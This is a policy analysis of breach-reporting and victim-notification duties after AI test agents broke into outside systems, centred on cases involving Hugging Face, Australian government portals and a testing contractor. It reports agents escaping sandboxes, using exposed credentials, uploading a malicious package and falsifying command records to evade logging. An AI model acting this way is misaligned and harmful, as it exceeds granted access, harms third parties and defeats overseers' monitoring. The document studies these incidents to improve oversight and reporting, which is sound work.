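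CISA also wants to stop companies from dragging out the preliminary analysis. According to Morrison Foerster's *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities*, the agency expects technical experts rather than executives to do this analysis, and expects it to take "hours, not days". That would matter for a company like OpenAI, whose leaders in early July didn't know about the agents' message board although other staff had seen it. If the engineers have enough facts for a reasonable belief, the company can't easily argue that the reporting period starts only when its leaders find out.

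### What the victim and the developer don't know

A victim can know that someone has broken in without knowing who. Hugging Face was in this position from about 13 July, although its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said the company suspected a leading AI lab. Cameron writes in *The five-day gap*, an analysis for Legal IT Insider, that the commercial AI models Hugging Face first used for its forensic work refused to help, because their safety features couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open model that it ran on its own machines.

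Most victims' reporting deadlines run whether or not they know who the attacker was, including CIRCIA's, as the National Law Review explains. CISA proposes a 24-hour deadline for adding new facts, so Hugging Face would have had until 21 July to name OpenAI. Cameron argues that many decisions after a breach, including whether and when to report it, depend on knowing who the attacker was. This is true in some cases, because the attacker's identity can affect insurance cover and the tests in NIS2 and DORA for whether an intrusion was malicious.

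A developer can have the opposite problem, knowing that its agents did something strange on its own systems but not that they harmed anyone else. This is harder for reporting laws to handle, because a duty to report harm to others can't start until the developer learns of the harm. On 17 July the agents responsible were on OpenAI's servers, while OpenAI, as a customer, was asking Hugging Face whether its own data was safe.

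The *attribution gap* is the time from when the victim detects a breach to when the developer is identified. In this case it was about seven days, from 13 to 20 July. (Cameron's five days run from Hugging Face's public notice to OpenAI's public statement.) The gap also hurt OpenAI. Its ExploitGym tests continued until 19 July, and that afternoon agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a store in OpenAI's own cloud. Hugging Face might have prevented this by calling OpenAI on 14 July, but it didn't know which developer to call.

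### The Hugging Face dates under each clock

For illustration, the table assumes that each law applied and that the company had reached whatever conclusion that law requires by the date at the top of the column. The AI laws place no duty on victims, so the victims' cells for those laws have no date.

| Clock | OpenAI, from 5 July (takeover of its own server) | Hugging Face, from 13 July (probable detection) | OpenAI, from 20 July (attribution) |
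|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning: 24 hours from awareness | 6 July | 14 July | 21 July |
| NIS2 notification and GDPR: 72 hours from awareness | 8 July | 16 July | 23 July |
| CIRCIA: 72 hours from reasonable belief | 8 July | 16 July | 23 July |
| New York and Illinois: 72 hours from reasonable belief | 8 July | – | 23 July |
| SEC: four business days from a finding of materiality | 9 July | 17 July | 24 July |
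| EU Code of Practice: five days from awareness that the model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | 10 July | – | 25 July |
| California: 15 days from discovery | 20 July | – | 4 August |

The first column counts deadlines from 19:50 on 5 July, by which time OpenAI had opened a security incident. Using Willison's date of 4 July would move the 72-hour deadline to 7 July. On either date, the 72-hour deadline came before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

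California's 15-day deadline, counted from 5 July, would have fallen on 20 July. A developer that waited until then could have filed a report about one of its own servers on the same day it learned that its agents had broken into another company.

### Could an early report have warned anyone?

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced activity on the server to ExploitGym agents. On 5 July, they found an unauthorised user account on the same server, changed settings, and plug-ins that allowed agents to run commands. They recognised that someone had administrator-level control, but they had no victim to name because the campaign that reached Hugging Face had not begun.

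A report at 19:50 on 8 July would have come almost 20 hours after the agents regained internet access and about 57 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems. An authority could have used that time to warn other users of the server software about the flaw, though OpenAI had already told the software's maker, JFrog, about it on 6 July.

To warn Hugging Face, someone would have had to know that it was a likely target, and there was some evidence that it was. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face tokens on 13 and 26 May, and around 26 May a team at OpenAI noticed some of the forbidden internet access. If OpenAI had connected this with the takeover of its server and warned Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have searched for exposed tokens and cancelled them. It might have found the 14 that agents discovered on 10 July in a public dataset on its platform. But nothing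 suggests that OpenAI had made the connection by 8 July, so its report would probably have described little more than an internal server problem.

A 24-hour early warning might have done more good, because it would have been due at 19:50 on 6 July, before OpenAI approved restarting its experiments on 7 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the first agent runs in the investigators' records to around 21:00 that evening. An authority would have had about a day to ask whether it was safe to restart, and someone at OpenAI would have had to answer. Keeping the tests off would have prevented the July breach, while a general warning to other companies might have achieved nothing.

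Early reports might also have shortened the attribution gap. By the time the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI had named that server in a report on 8 July, and Hugging Face had named it in a report on 16 July, an authority could have matched the two four days earlier. This assumes that Hugging Face had found the name by 16 July, which neither company has said, and that both reports went to the same authority.

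### How a clock goes wrong

Some companies want to finish investigating before they report. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after attribution. METR acknowledges that fully investigating an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A report filed after such an investigation can help regulators learn from the incident, but it is too late to warn anyone.

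A company can also delay the start of the reporting period by not investigating, because the period begins only when the company becomes aware of the incident. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this deliberately, but its responders understood on 27 June that agents were using the server as a message board and a way into other parts of the network, and they still let the run continue. An awareness test gives a company that stops investigating at this point more time to report than one whose engineers follow up every alert.

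Starting the clock too early causes different problems. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, which is far too many to start a clock every time one does something suspicious. Many of the resulting reports would also be useless, because nobody can do much with a report that an agent may have done something to an unnamed server.

An early report can be useful before anyone can explain the incident. Investigators often have details, such as the credentials and server name that connected the two companies, long before they know what happened.

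### Constructive knowledge

*Constructive knowledge* is one remedy for companies that don't look for breaches. It means treating a company as knowing what it would have known if it had been reasonably careful. HIPAA already treats a hospital as discovering a breach on the first day that anyone on its staff, other than the person who committed it, knows of it or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. A similar rule would treat an AI developer as knowing what one of its teams saw, even if another team's leaders never heard about it.

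California's Attorney General makes a related argument in a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from practices he considers risky, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

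The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so a ruling may not settle when any reporting period starts. The ruling could still show what a court expects a careful developer to notice.

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But a company can't plan around a deadline that a judge works out years later. In this case a judge could reasonably choose among several dates:

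| When OpenAI should arguably have known | End of 72 hours |
|---|---|
| 27 June, when responders traced the activity to its agents | 30 June |
| About 10 July, when its current monitoring would have raised an alarm | 13 July |
| 17 July, when it wrote to Hugging Face about the published breach | 20 July |

On 30 June, the breach of Hugging Face's production systems had not yet happened. The 10 July date is based on OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. A 72-hour deadline counted from that date would have fallen on 13 July, the day the intrusion ended. Counted from the latest date, the deadline falls on the day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face anyway.

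Constructive knowledge therefore seems more useful for setting penalties than for setting deadlines. A regulator could fine a developer for ignoring obvious signs without deciding the exact hour it should have understood them. A law could also set a time limit for investigating particular signs, such as an agent gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it. OpenAI now has an internal rule of this kind. Staff paged about a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A legal deadline for checking whether an agent had reached anyone else's systems could be much longer and still be useful.

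### Staged reports

A company has less reason to wait if it can send a short first notice and add facts as it learns them. NIS2 and the EU Code of Practice already work this way, and METR suggests that narrower initial investigations could supply basic facts sooner. On 6 July, OpenAI could have reported that agents had taken over a server and that it was still checking what else they had reached. It could have added technical details on 8 July and named Hugging Face on 20 July.

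The disadvantage of staged reports is the work they create when the company is busiest. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down almost all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model itself. It corrected its public account on 28 July, and on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. If each of these counted as substantial new information, a 24-hour deadline like CISA's for adding to a report would have required four more reports in a week. Some of the people writing them would also have been trying to contain the incident. Once every known victim has been able to protect itself, a weekly update would probably be enough.

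A company that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to put very little in its first notice. Lawmakers could prevent courts from treating the notice as an admission, but that protection shouldn't cover a company that deliberately leaves out what it knows.

### Minimum logging

A constructive knowledge standard could give developers a reason to keep fewer records, since records help prove what they should have noticed. A minimum logging rule would remove that option. It could require developers to record which outside addresses each test contacts and which credentials it uses, and to store the records where the agents can't change them.

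The transcripts of the July tests were incomplete. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' message board activity, and most transcripts were missing a small amount. More than 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had falsified, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. METR also reports that the move to a new server on 6 July erased the earlier message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, and a logging rule should require this before any rebuild.

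Even with complete logs, investigators may not understand what happened in time. METR received over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, some of whose errors went unnoticed for a while. No developer could do this work within 24 hours. It included six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over 18 days, and used about $400,000 in computing credits.

A list of outside connections would be much quicker to check, and might have shown agents trying to fetch files from Hugging Face as early as 8 July. It would have been less useful a few days later, when agents sent some of their requests through a website screenshot service and the application they had taken over on Modal. For those requests, the list would have shown connections to those services, not Hugging Face.

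## Telling the organisation that was breached

Hugging Face had already caught the intruder when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, but other victims may never notice an intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia's Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency concerned. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

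A victim that doesn't know about a breach can't fix the vulnerability, change its passwords or meet its own reporting deadlines. The developer may be the only one who can tell the victim, but no law examined so far gives developers a general duty to do so.

### No general duty to warn a stranger

Several laws require one organisation to tell another about a breach when the two already do business together. Under the GDPR, a processor must tell the controller, and under HIPAA, a business associate must tell the hospital. The AI laws of the US states and the EU apply to developers whether or not they do business with the victim, but the report goes to an authority rather than to the victim. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that no US legislation requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. That is correct for disclosure to victims, but California's SB 53 can require a report to the state.

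A developer whose agent breaks into another organisation's server has no duty equivalent to the one California places on a driver who scrapes an unattended car. The driver must find the owner or leave a note with a name and address, and must also tell the police.

A contract could create a duty to tell the victim, but the developer and the victim seldom have one, though OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face. Online services often require customers to report misuse of their own accounts, but that wouldn't obviously cover an agent that got in using other people's accounts. The contract between a developer and its testing contractor is more promising, because it could require whichever of them finds a breach to warn the victim. Victims can't normally enforce a contract they didn't sign, but English law allows it if the contract expressly gives them that right, and US courts have a similar rule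 for people the contract is meant to benefit.

Negligence law comes closer to a general duty. English and American courts don't usually require people to warn strangers of danger, but they make an exception for people who created the danger. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, puts a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm, even if that conduct wasn't wrongful. If an agent changes the doses in a hospital's medication records, the developer sees this in its logs but tells nobody, and a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose three days later, the developer would struggle to argue that it had no duty to warn the hospital.

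The argument is much weaker if the victim loses only money. Courts in both countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation. The victim would also have to prove that an earlier warning would have prevented the loss. And because a court decides these questions years afterwards, a security team can't use negligence law to work out whether it has a day or a month to warn the victim.

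Data-protection law helps even less. A developer that keeps patient files its agent copied may have to tell the patients, but it would have to tell the hospital only under a strained reading of "maintains" in California's law. Neither rule applies if the agent took only system files.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training an experimental internal model on research questions, which it was supposed to answer from published statistics. According to OpenAI's apology, reproduced at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services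 Australia, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page.

| Date and time in Canberra | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
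| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and notify the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber defence |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

Most of these dates come from a timeline that Information Age built from documents the government tabled in parliament in November. The dates for the Signals Directorate and for the agency's first questions to OpenAI come from the Guardian, via Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

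Press reports give the delay as 84 days because Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. That is the US date of the breach, whereas the date used for the email is Australian. The delay was 83 days when both dates are in Canberra time.

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 of those days. It found the activity while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. It knew about the breach for at least the last 29 days. Better monitoring might have shortened the first period, but a duty to warn the victim could have shortened only the second.

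OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to that breach, when Hugging Face was already publicly hunting for the intruder. It took about a month to contact the victim of the Medicare breach, which needed a prompt message more because it didn't know it had been breached. Two cases don't prove a pattern, and the Medicare breach came out of a huge review with many other victims to deal with.

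OpenAI emailed an address that, according to Information Age, Services Australia had set up for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Fischer and Presta call it a general public inbox, and critics have made much of the choice, but it was reasonable. The wording of the email was the problem. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", so the agency's staff treated the email as a vulnerability report and spent several days checking that the weakness was real. OpenAI could have told them in the subject line that somebody had already used it.

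The email was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote in it that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but in its apology of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email alone would have had no reason to change those passwords or keys for another 18 days.

Some of what was disputed in September is now settled. Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server, and OpenAI has confirmed in its apology that the model wrote files. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) had noted that OpenAI's published account didn't corroborate Albanese's claim, though OpenAI had already mentioned a small test file in its email. The word "hack" is also fair, because OpenAI has since accepted that the model gained "non-public access". Novaknown had questioned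 the word because the portal was open to anyone. In early October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

The agents had also used three other government websites in the same month. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, gives the dates on which OpenAI told each agency:

| Agency | What the agents did, according to OpenAI | When OpenAI told it |
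|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, wrote files, and took internal files, credentials and statistics | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed key to retrieve reporting settings and survey statistics | 10 September |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Used credentials supplied by a public map tool to get settings and logs | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Failed to get past access controls, then downloaded data that appears to have been public | 24 September |

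The institute therefore heard from OpenAI on the day Albanese's announcement made the news. The list may be incomplete, because Information Age referred in October to at least five government websites.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the access and for its handling of the response. It had planned to give the agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, but now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kwon told the hearing that it is "better to inform even with partial information", and to use channels that reach several parts of government. OpenAI has also tightened network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and promised a taskforce of outside experts to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. Australia's government has accepted a review's advice to consider such rules, but EconoTimes notes in *Australia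 Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) that this creates no new duty.

### Irregular and its four clients

Irregular is a security firm that tests models for AI developers. Some of its tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access, and they attacked real organisations. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) dates the incidents to May and reports that Irregular says this one problem caused the breaches by models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

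The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real internet domain. OpenAI (2026) explains that its model attacked the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation, and then found and used credentials there. Anthropic's models got into three organisations, mostly through weak passwords and unprotected access points. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that one of the models uploaded a malicious package to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Gemini broke into the systems of three companies, and Meta's model hacked an outside service.

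| Developer | When Irregular told it | When the public learned | Did the victims know before the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late July | End of July | Not clear |
| OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Meta | Late July | First week of August | Not clear |
| Google | Late July | About 18 September | Not clear |

Even for OpenAI, there is little evidence. OpenAI said on 4 August that "affected third parties were notified" but didn't say when or by whom. If Irregular sent the notice on the day it told OpenAI, the victim was notified about two months after the intrusion. If OpenAI sent it on 4 August, the victim had hardly any warning before the news broke.

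Google's delay attracted the most criticism. Fischer and Presta object that Google told the public nearly two months after Irregular's message, and only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for a comment. But a private call in July would have mattered more to the three companies than a public statement. Google's later silence did them little harm if they got that call. Otherwise, they could not have learned from press coverage of the other developers that they were affected. On 7 August Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any more of its clients were affected, although it later said it had told the relevant developers in late July.

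A contractor can usually warn victims sooner than the developer can, because it runs the test and so normally holds the network records and notices the breach first. Only the contractor, Irregular, could see that the same mistake had affected four clients. Each developer knew only about its own model and might have taken the breach for an isolated accident.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, had a similar incident in July. On 28 July its monitoring detected unusual data transfers from tests started three days earlier, and it contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August that one of the company's models had been involved. Six days is tolerable for telling the AI developer once the tests have stopped. But Martin reports that during the same evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 slipped harmful code into a real software project and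 targeted software developers with phishing emails, and the people affected needed to be told within hours.

Whichever company discovers the breach, the developer or its testing contractor, should warn the victim and copy in the other. If the contractor discovers it, the developer should ask for proof that the victim has acknowledged the warning, and call the victim itself if there is none. Otherwise each company may assume that the other has warned the victim. The testing contract should set out these duties and free the contractor from any confidentiality clause that would stop it from naming the developer to the victim. OpenAI promised in August to establish clearer notification and escalation processes for outside tests.

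### Whom to contact, and how soon

In September, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting what OpenAI calls misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Until there is one, developers have to write their own rules for contacting victims, and the cases of 2026 suggest what to include.

The developer should first phone someone on the victim's security team, then send a written message that this person can forward. Many organisations publish a security contact on their website, often in a standard file called security.txt, and this is a good place to start. The staff who read email sent there expect reports of weaknesses and may check only once a day, so the subject line should state that an intrusion has taken place, and when.

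Both sides need to check whom they are dealing with. The developer should take the phone number from the victim's public website or a national cyber agency, never from files that its agent collected. The victim has more reason to be suspicious, because an unexpected message that announces a breach and offers evidence is what a fraudster would send. The developer's message should therefore have no links or attachments, and should invite the victim to ring the developer's published switchboard number and ask for the security team.

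The right speed depends on what could still go wrong:

| What the developer knows | When to make contact |
|---|---|
| The agent may still be inside, took credentials that may still work, or changed something that affects people's safety | At once, by phone, at any hour |
| The agent got in, but the developer has stopped it and no urgent danger remains | Within 24 hours of identifying the victim |
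| The agent probably got in, but the records are incomplete | Within 24 hours, marked as unconfirmed |
| The agent tried to get in and failed | Within about a week |

No law sets these times. If OpenAI had followed them, it would have contacted Services Australia by 13 August, or sooner if it had noticed the stolen credentials. It could have told the Institute of Health and Welfare a few days later.

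A developer that reviews old test runs may find dozens of victims at once. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review about 50 petabytes of data. A developer in this position can't fully investigate every case within a day, but it can send every victim a short notice. It should start with those whose systems still have the same vulnerability or whose stolen passwords still work.

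### What to put in the message

A first message can be short. For example:

> Between 04:10 and 04:55 UTC on 3 March 2027, an AI model that we were testing entered your reporting server without permission. It connected from 192.0.2.17 and logged in to the account "export". It read about 40 files and left behind a new file called tmp_check. We stopped the model at 05:30 UTC. We have not yet checked whether the files contained personal data or passwords. Please change the password for that account and keep your logs from 1 March onwards. We have kept our logs and can share them today. To confirm that this message is genuine, please ring the switchboard number on our website and ask for the security duty officer.

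The victim will use the times and network addresses to search its own logs, so the times need a time zone, as the confusion over 84 days shows. If the agent went through other services, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the developer should list those too. Otherwise, the victim may search for the wrong address and find nothing.

The message should name the accounts involved but leave out their passwords and keys, since other people may read the inbox. It should also list everything the agent left behind. A forgotten test file is mostly a nuisance, but a new user account or an altered program could let somebody else in.

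The developer has to be careful with the phrase "no evidence". OpenAI may have used it sincerely about credentials in September, but a busy reader will take it as an all-clear. If nobody has looked yet, the developer should say so. It should also correct mistakes as soon as it finds them, rather than waiting for the final report.

The request to keep logs is easy to forget, but it can be the most urgent part of the notice. Many organisations delete detailed logs after 30 or 90 days, so a victim notified after 83 days may already have lost the records needed to check the developer's account. The developer should also exempt its own transcripts from routine deletion.

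### When the victim is unknown or doesn't answer

Sometimes the developer has only a network address, which often belongs to a cloud company rather than the customer using it. The cloud company may refuse to name its customer, but it can forward a message and confirm that the customer received it. If a key was stolen, the service that issued it can usually cancel it straight away, even before anyone has found the owner.

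The PyPI case is harder because the owners of the 15 systems had no connection with the test, and a developer may know such machines only by their IP addresses. PyPI's operators can remove the package, and internet providers can pass a warning to the owners. If some owners still can't be found, the developer should publish the package's name, the dates and the traces it leaves, so that people can check their own machines.

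A national cyber agency should relay the developer's warning if the developer can't identify the breached organisation within a day or so, or if nobody there has acknowledged the warning by the end of the next working day. In an emergency, the developer should ask the agency for help immediately. The agency often has a trusted contact at the organisation, and staff are more likely to believe an official they know than a stranger from an AI company. If the organisation is in another country, agencies can pass the warning on through their own networks.

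The developer should copy the national cyber security agency into its first message to a breached government department, hospital or power company. If OpenAI had copied the Australian Signals Directorate into its email of 10 September, the Directorate could have known about the breach five days sooner. The developer should still contact the organisation directly, because an agency handling hundreds of cases may take days to forward a message.

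The police are a better choice when people are in immediate danger, or when the developer has evidence that somebody else is exploiting what its agent did, for example by selling the stolen passwords. They are less useful for routinely passing on a warning, because they may want to keep the matter quiet while they investigate, and the developer could be a suspect.

### What vulnerability disclosure can contribute

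Security researchers have spent decades working out how to tell a software company about a flaw in its product. They use a published contact, expect an acknowledgement, agree on a date for going public, and call in a neutral coordinator when a company ignores them. All of these practices also apply well to telling an organisation that it was breached.

AI developers already know how to tell another organisation about a security problem. OpenAI has a policy for reporting flaws it discovers in other organisations' software, including flaws it finds while using that software. In July it reported a flaw in JFrog's server software to JFrog within about a day of opening a security incident. But the policy is about defects in products, so it might not cover a case in which an agent gains access by using a weak password.

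The timetable carries over much less well. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. The secrecy protects users while nobody else knows about the flaw. Project Zero cuts the period to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and a developer-caused breach is closer to that situation because an intruder has already used it. Even those seven days are time for the company to act before publication, so they don't justify a researcher taking a week to decide whether to tell the company.

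If an agent gets into a hospital's systems through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the developer has to tell the hospital about the intrusion and the software's maker about the flaw. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reported both the intrusion and the flaw, and worked with Hugging Face on the forensic investigation.

### Reasons for waiting

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". That is reasonable, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time, and a company that receives several may stop reading the warnings.

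But a false alarm costs far less than an undetected intrusion. Suppose that checking a false alarm costs an organisation €5,000 in staff time, while not knowing about a real intrusion would cost it €200,000 on average. A warning is then worth sending whenever the chance that the agent got in is above 2.5%. These figures are invented, and €5,000 would be a heavier burden for a small charity than for a bank. Still, a developer that waits until it is nearly certain of a breach has almost certainly waited too long. It can limit false alarms by sending urgent notices only when it has some evidence of entry, such as a successful login or a copied file, rather than after every attempt to get in.

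Lawyers worry more about admissions. US courts generally let a victim use a company's own statements against it. Some reporting laws protect reports to regulators, but that protection doesn't cover a private email. The worry has some basis, as none of Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta answered when Martin asked whether victims were considering legal action. An insurer may also object if a company accepts liability without asking first.

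Most of the legal risk of telling the victim is manageable. The example message includes facts about times, accounts and files, but nothing about whether anyone was careless. A victim that sued would probably get those facts from the developer's logs anyway. In England, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. The developer can tell its insurer on the same day, but it shouldn't wait for a reply before warning the victim. Keeping quiet is also a legal risk, because the developer could also be sued over any harm that a prompt warning would have prevented.

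When the intruder is a criminal gang, investigators sometimes keep quiet so that the gang isn't tipped off and doesn't destroy evidence or rush to do damage. A developer has less reason to keep quiet, because it can stop its own agent. It should do so before it emails the victim, because an agent with administrator rights might be able to read the victim's email. If the developer isn't sure that every copy has stopped, it should phone instead. Other attackers could still use an open security hole after the agent has stopped, but they would learn of it from a public statement, not from a private message to the security team.

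The documents tabled in Canberra show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. That is a good reason to tell the victim before the public, and to say when the announcement will come. A developer should propose a date to the victim, give it a chance to correct the facts, and move the date if the weakness still hasn't been fixed. It shouldn't let the victim postpone publication indefinitely, particularly if other organisations have the same weakness and don't know it.

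## Choosing which law should carry a developer's duty to report

When an AI developer's model breaks into someone else's systems, the developer seldom has a clear duty to tell a regulator and almost never has a duty to tell the victim. A legislature could change this by requiring whoever causes a breach to report it under cyber law, by broadening the conditions that trigger reporting under AI laws, or by creating a national regime for AI incidents. It could also leave reporting to the companies and rely on industry agreements and outside assessors.

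The choice depends mainly on what the reports are for. Cyber law is a good fit for a duty meant to protect victims, and AI law for one meant to teach governments how models go wrong. Most advocates want the reports to serve both purposes to some extent, which makes their disagreements easy to miss.

### Three test events

Three hypothetical events illustrate the differences. In each, a developer testing an unreleased model finds out the same day what its agent has done, and nobody is hurt.

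- An agent guesses a weak password, logs in to a flower shop's web server and leaves a minute later without taking any data.
- An agent gets administrator rights on the network of a company that supplies electricity to 300,000 homes. The lights stay on, and the company notices nothing.
- An agent breaks out of its sandbox and takes over one of the developer's own servers. Staff stop it before it leaves the developer's network.

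Today the flower shop would probably hear nothing. The power company would have to report under NIS2, or under CIRCIA once the final rule takes effect, but only after it learned of the intrusion. Under California law, the developer might have to report the caught escape if the agent had deceived the developer and the event showed a large enough increase in risk.

### Making whoever causes a breach report it

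A legislature could add one duty to a law such as CIRCIA or NIS2. A company that learns its AI system has entered another organisation's systems without permission would have to tell the victim and the national cyber agency. The closest proposal is the UK government's amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but ministers have yet to decide, through secondary legislation, whether developers must report anything.

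Cyber agencies already take reports at short notice and know how to reach a power company's security team. Cyber laws also base the duty to report on access to systems, so a report can be due even if nobody is injured.

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the recent testing failures came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and not from models outsmarting their keepers. That argument is a further reason to treat these events as cyber incidents. Thallam suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime. It could do so in a new AI law, but his diagnosis fits an amended CIRCIA at least as well.

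He is clearly right about the tests that Irregular ran, where a misconfiguration gave the models internet access and weak passwords accounted for much of the rest of the breach. He is only partly right about Hugging Face. Better separation between OpenAI's test servers and the internet might well have contained the agents, but they exploited a previously unknown flaw, got out again soon after OpenAI rebuilt the server, and falsified records of their own commands. A report that covered only firewalls would have left out much of what governments most wanted to know.

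A duty on "whoever causes" a breach could cover almost anyone, including the maker of the software whose flaw let the agent in. The law would therefore have to name the company that was running the model, and the developer too if a contractor was running it. The objection that the duty forces companies to incriminate themselves is weak in the United States, where companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. Even for individuals, the Supreme Court in *California v. Byers* (1971) upheld California's requirement that drivers stop and identify themselves after an accident.

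The more serious weakness is that a cyber law would have no reason to cover the caught escape, except perhaps as an incident on the developer's own systems. It would also miss odd behaviour that involves no break-in. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. A government would surely want to hear about this, but it is hard to call it a cyber incident.

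Whether the flower shop learns of the breach depends on the reporting threshold. If the law kept CIRCIA's requirement of a "substantial" impact, the developer would not have to tell the shop. If every successful entry counted, the developer would have to report even the shop's breach to CISA. The law should use two thresholds, so that the developer tells every victim but reports only serious breaches to the agency.

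### Widening the trigger in AI laws

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois already require the developer to report, but only when an incident involves serious harm or a dangerous kind of deception. Arnold and Llerena want model theft and loss of control to be reportable even when nobody is harmed. They would also keep deception as a sufficient reason to report but no longer require it.

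More broadly, they argue that a report should be due when it is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They suggest three kinds of information: unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. All three test events would probably qualify, at least as security failures.

They argue that because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, a legislature can demand such reports often without much burden and reserve the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

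This principle is persuasive but would make a poor legal test, because an engineer who finds an escaped agent can't tell whether the event would surprise a regulator. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have a narrow power to make rules about what companies must report. An agency could list events that staff can recognise from their logs, such as an agent reaching the internet from an isolated test. It could also drop events once they are well understood, since an agent guessing a weak password may be instructive in 2026 but routine by 2028.

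The same rulemaking power would let an agency ask for better reports. Arnold and Llerena want reports to cover how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the model had, and how long the company took to detect the breach. They would also add investigative powers, because officials often don't know what to ask until something serious has happened. Companies may object that an agency could use rulemaking to undo a compromise, since California's legislature deliberately narrowed its reporting trigger. A statute could address part of that concern by limiting how much information the agency may require in a basic report.

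GovAI also wants wider triggers that cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. But it puts more weight on what happens after the report. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, and follow-up checks that the developer has fixed the failure. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, likewise finds that the state laws require reports but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep.

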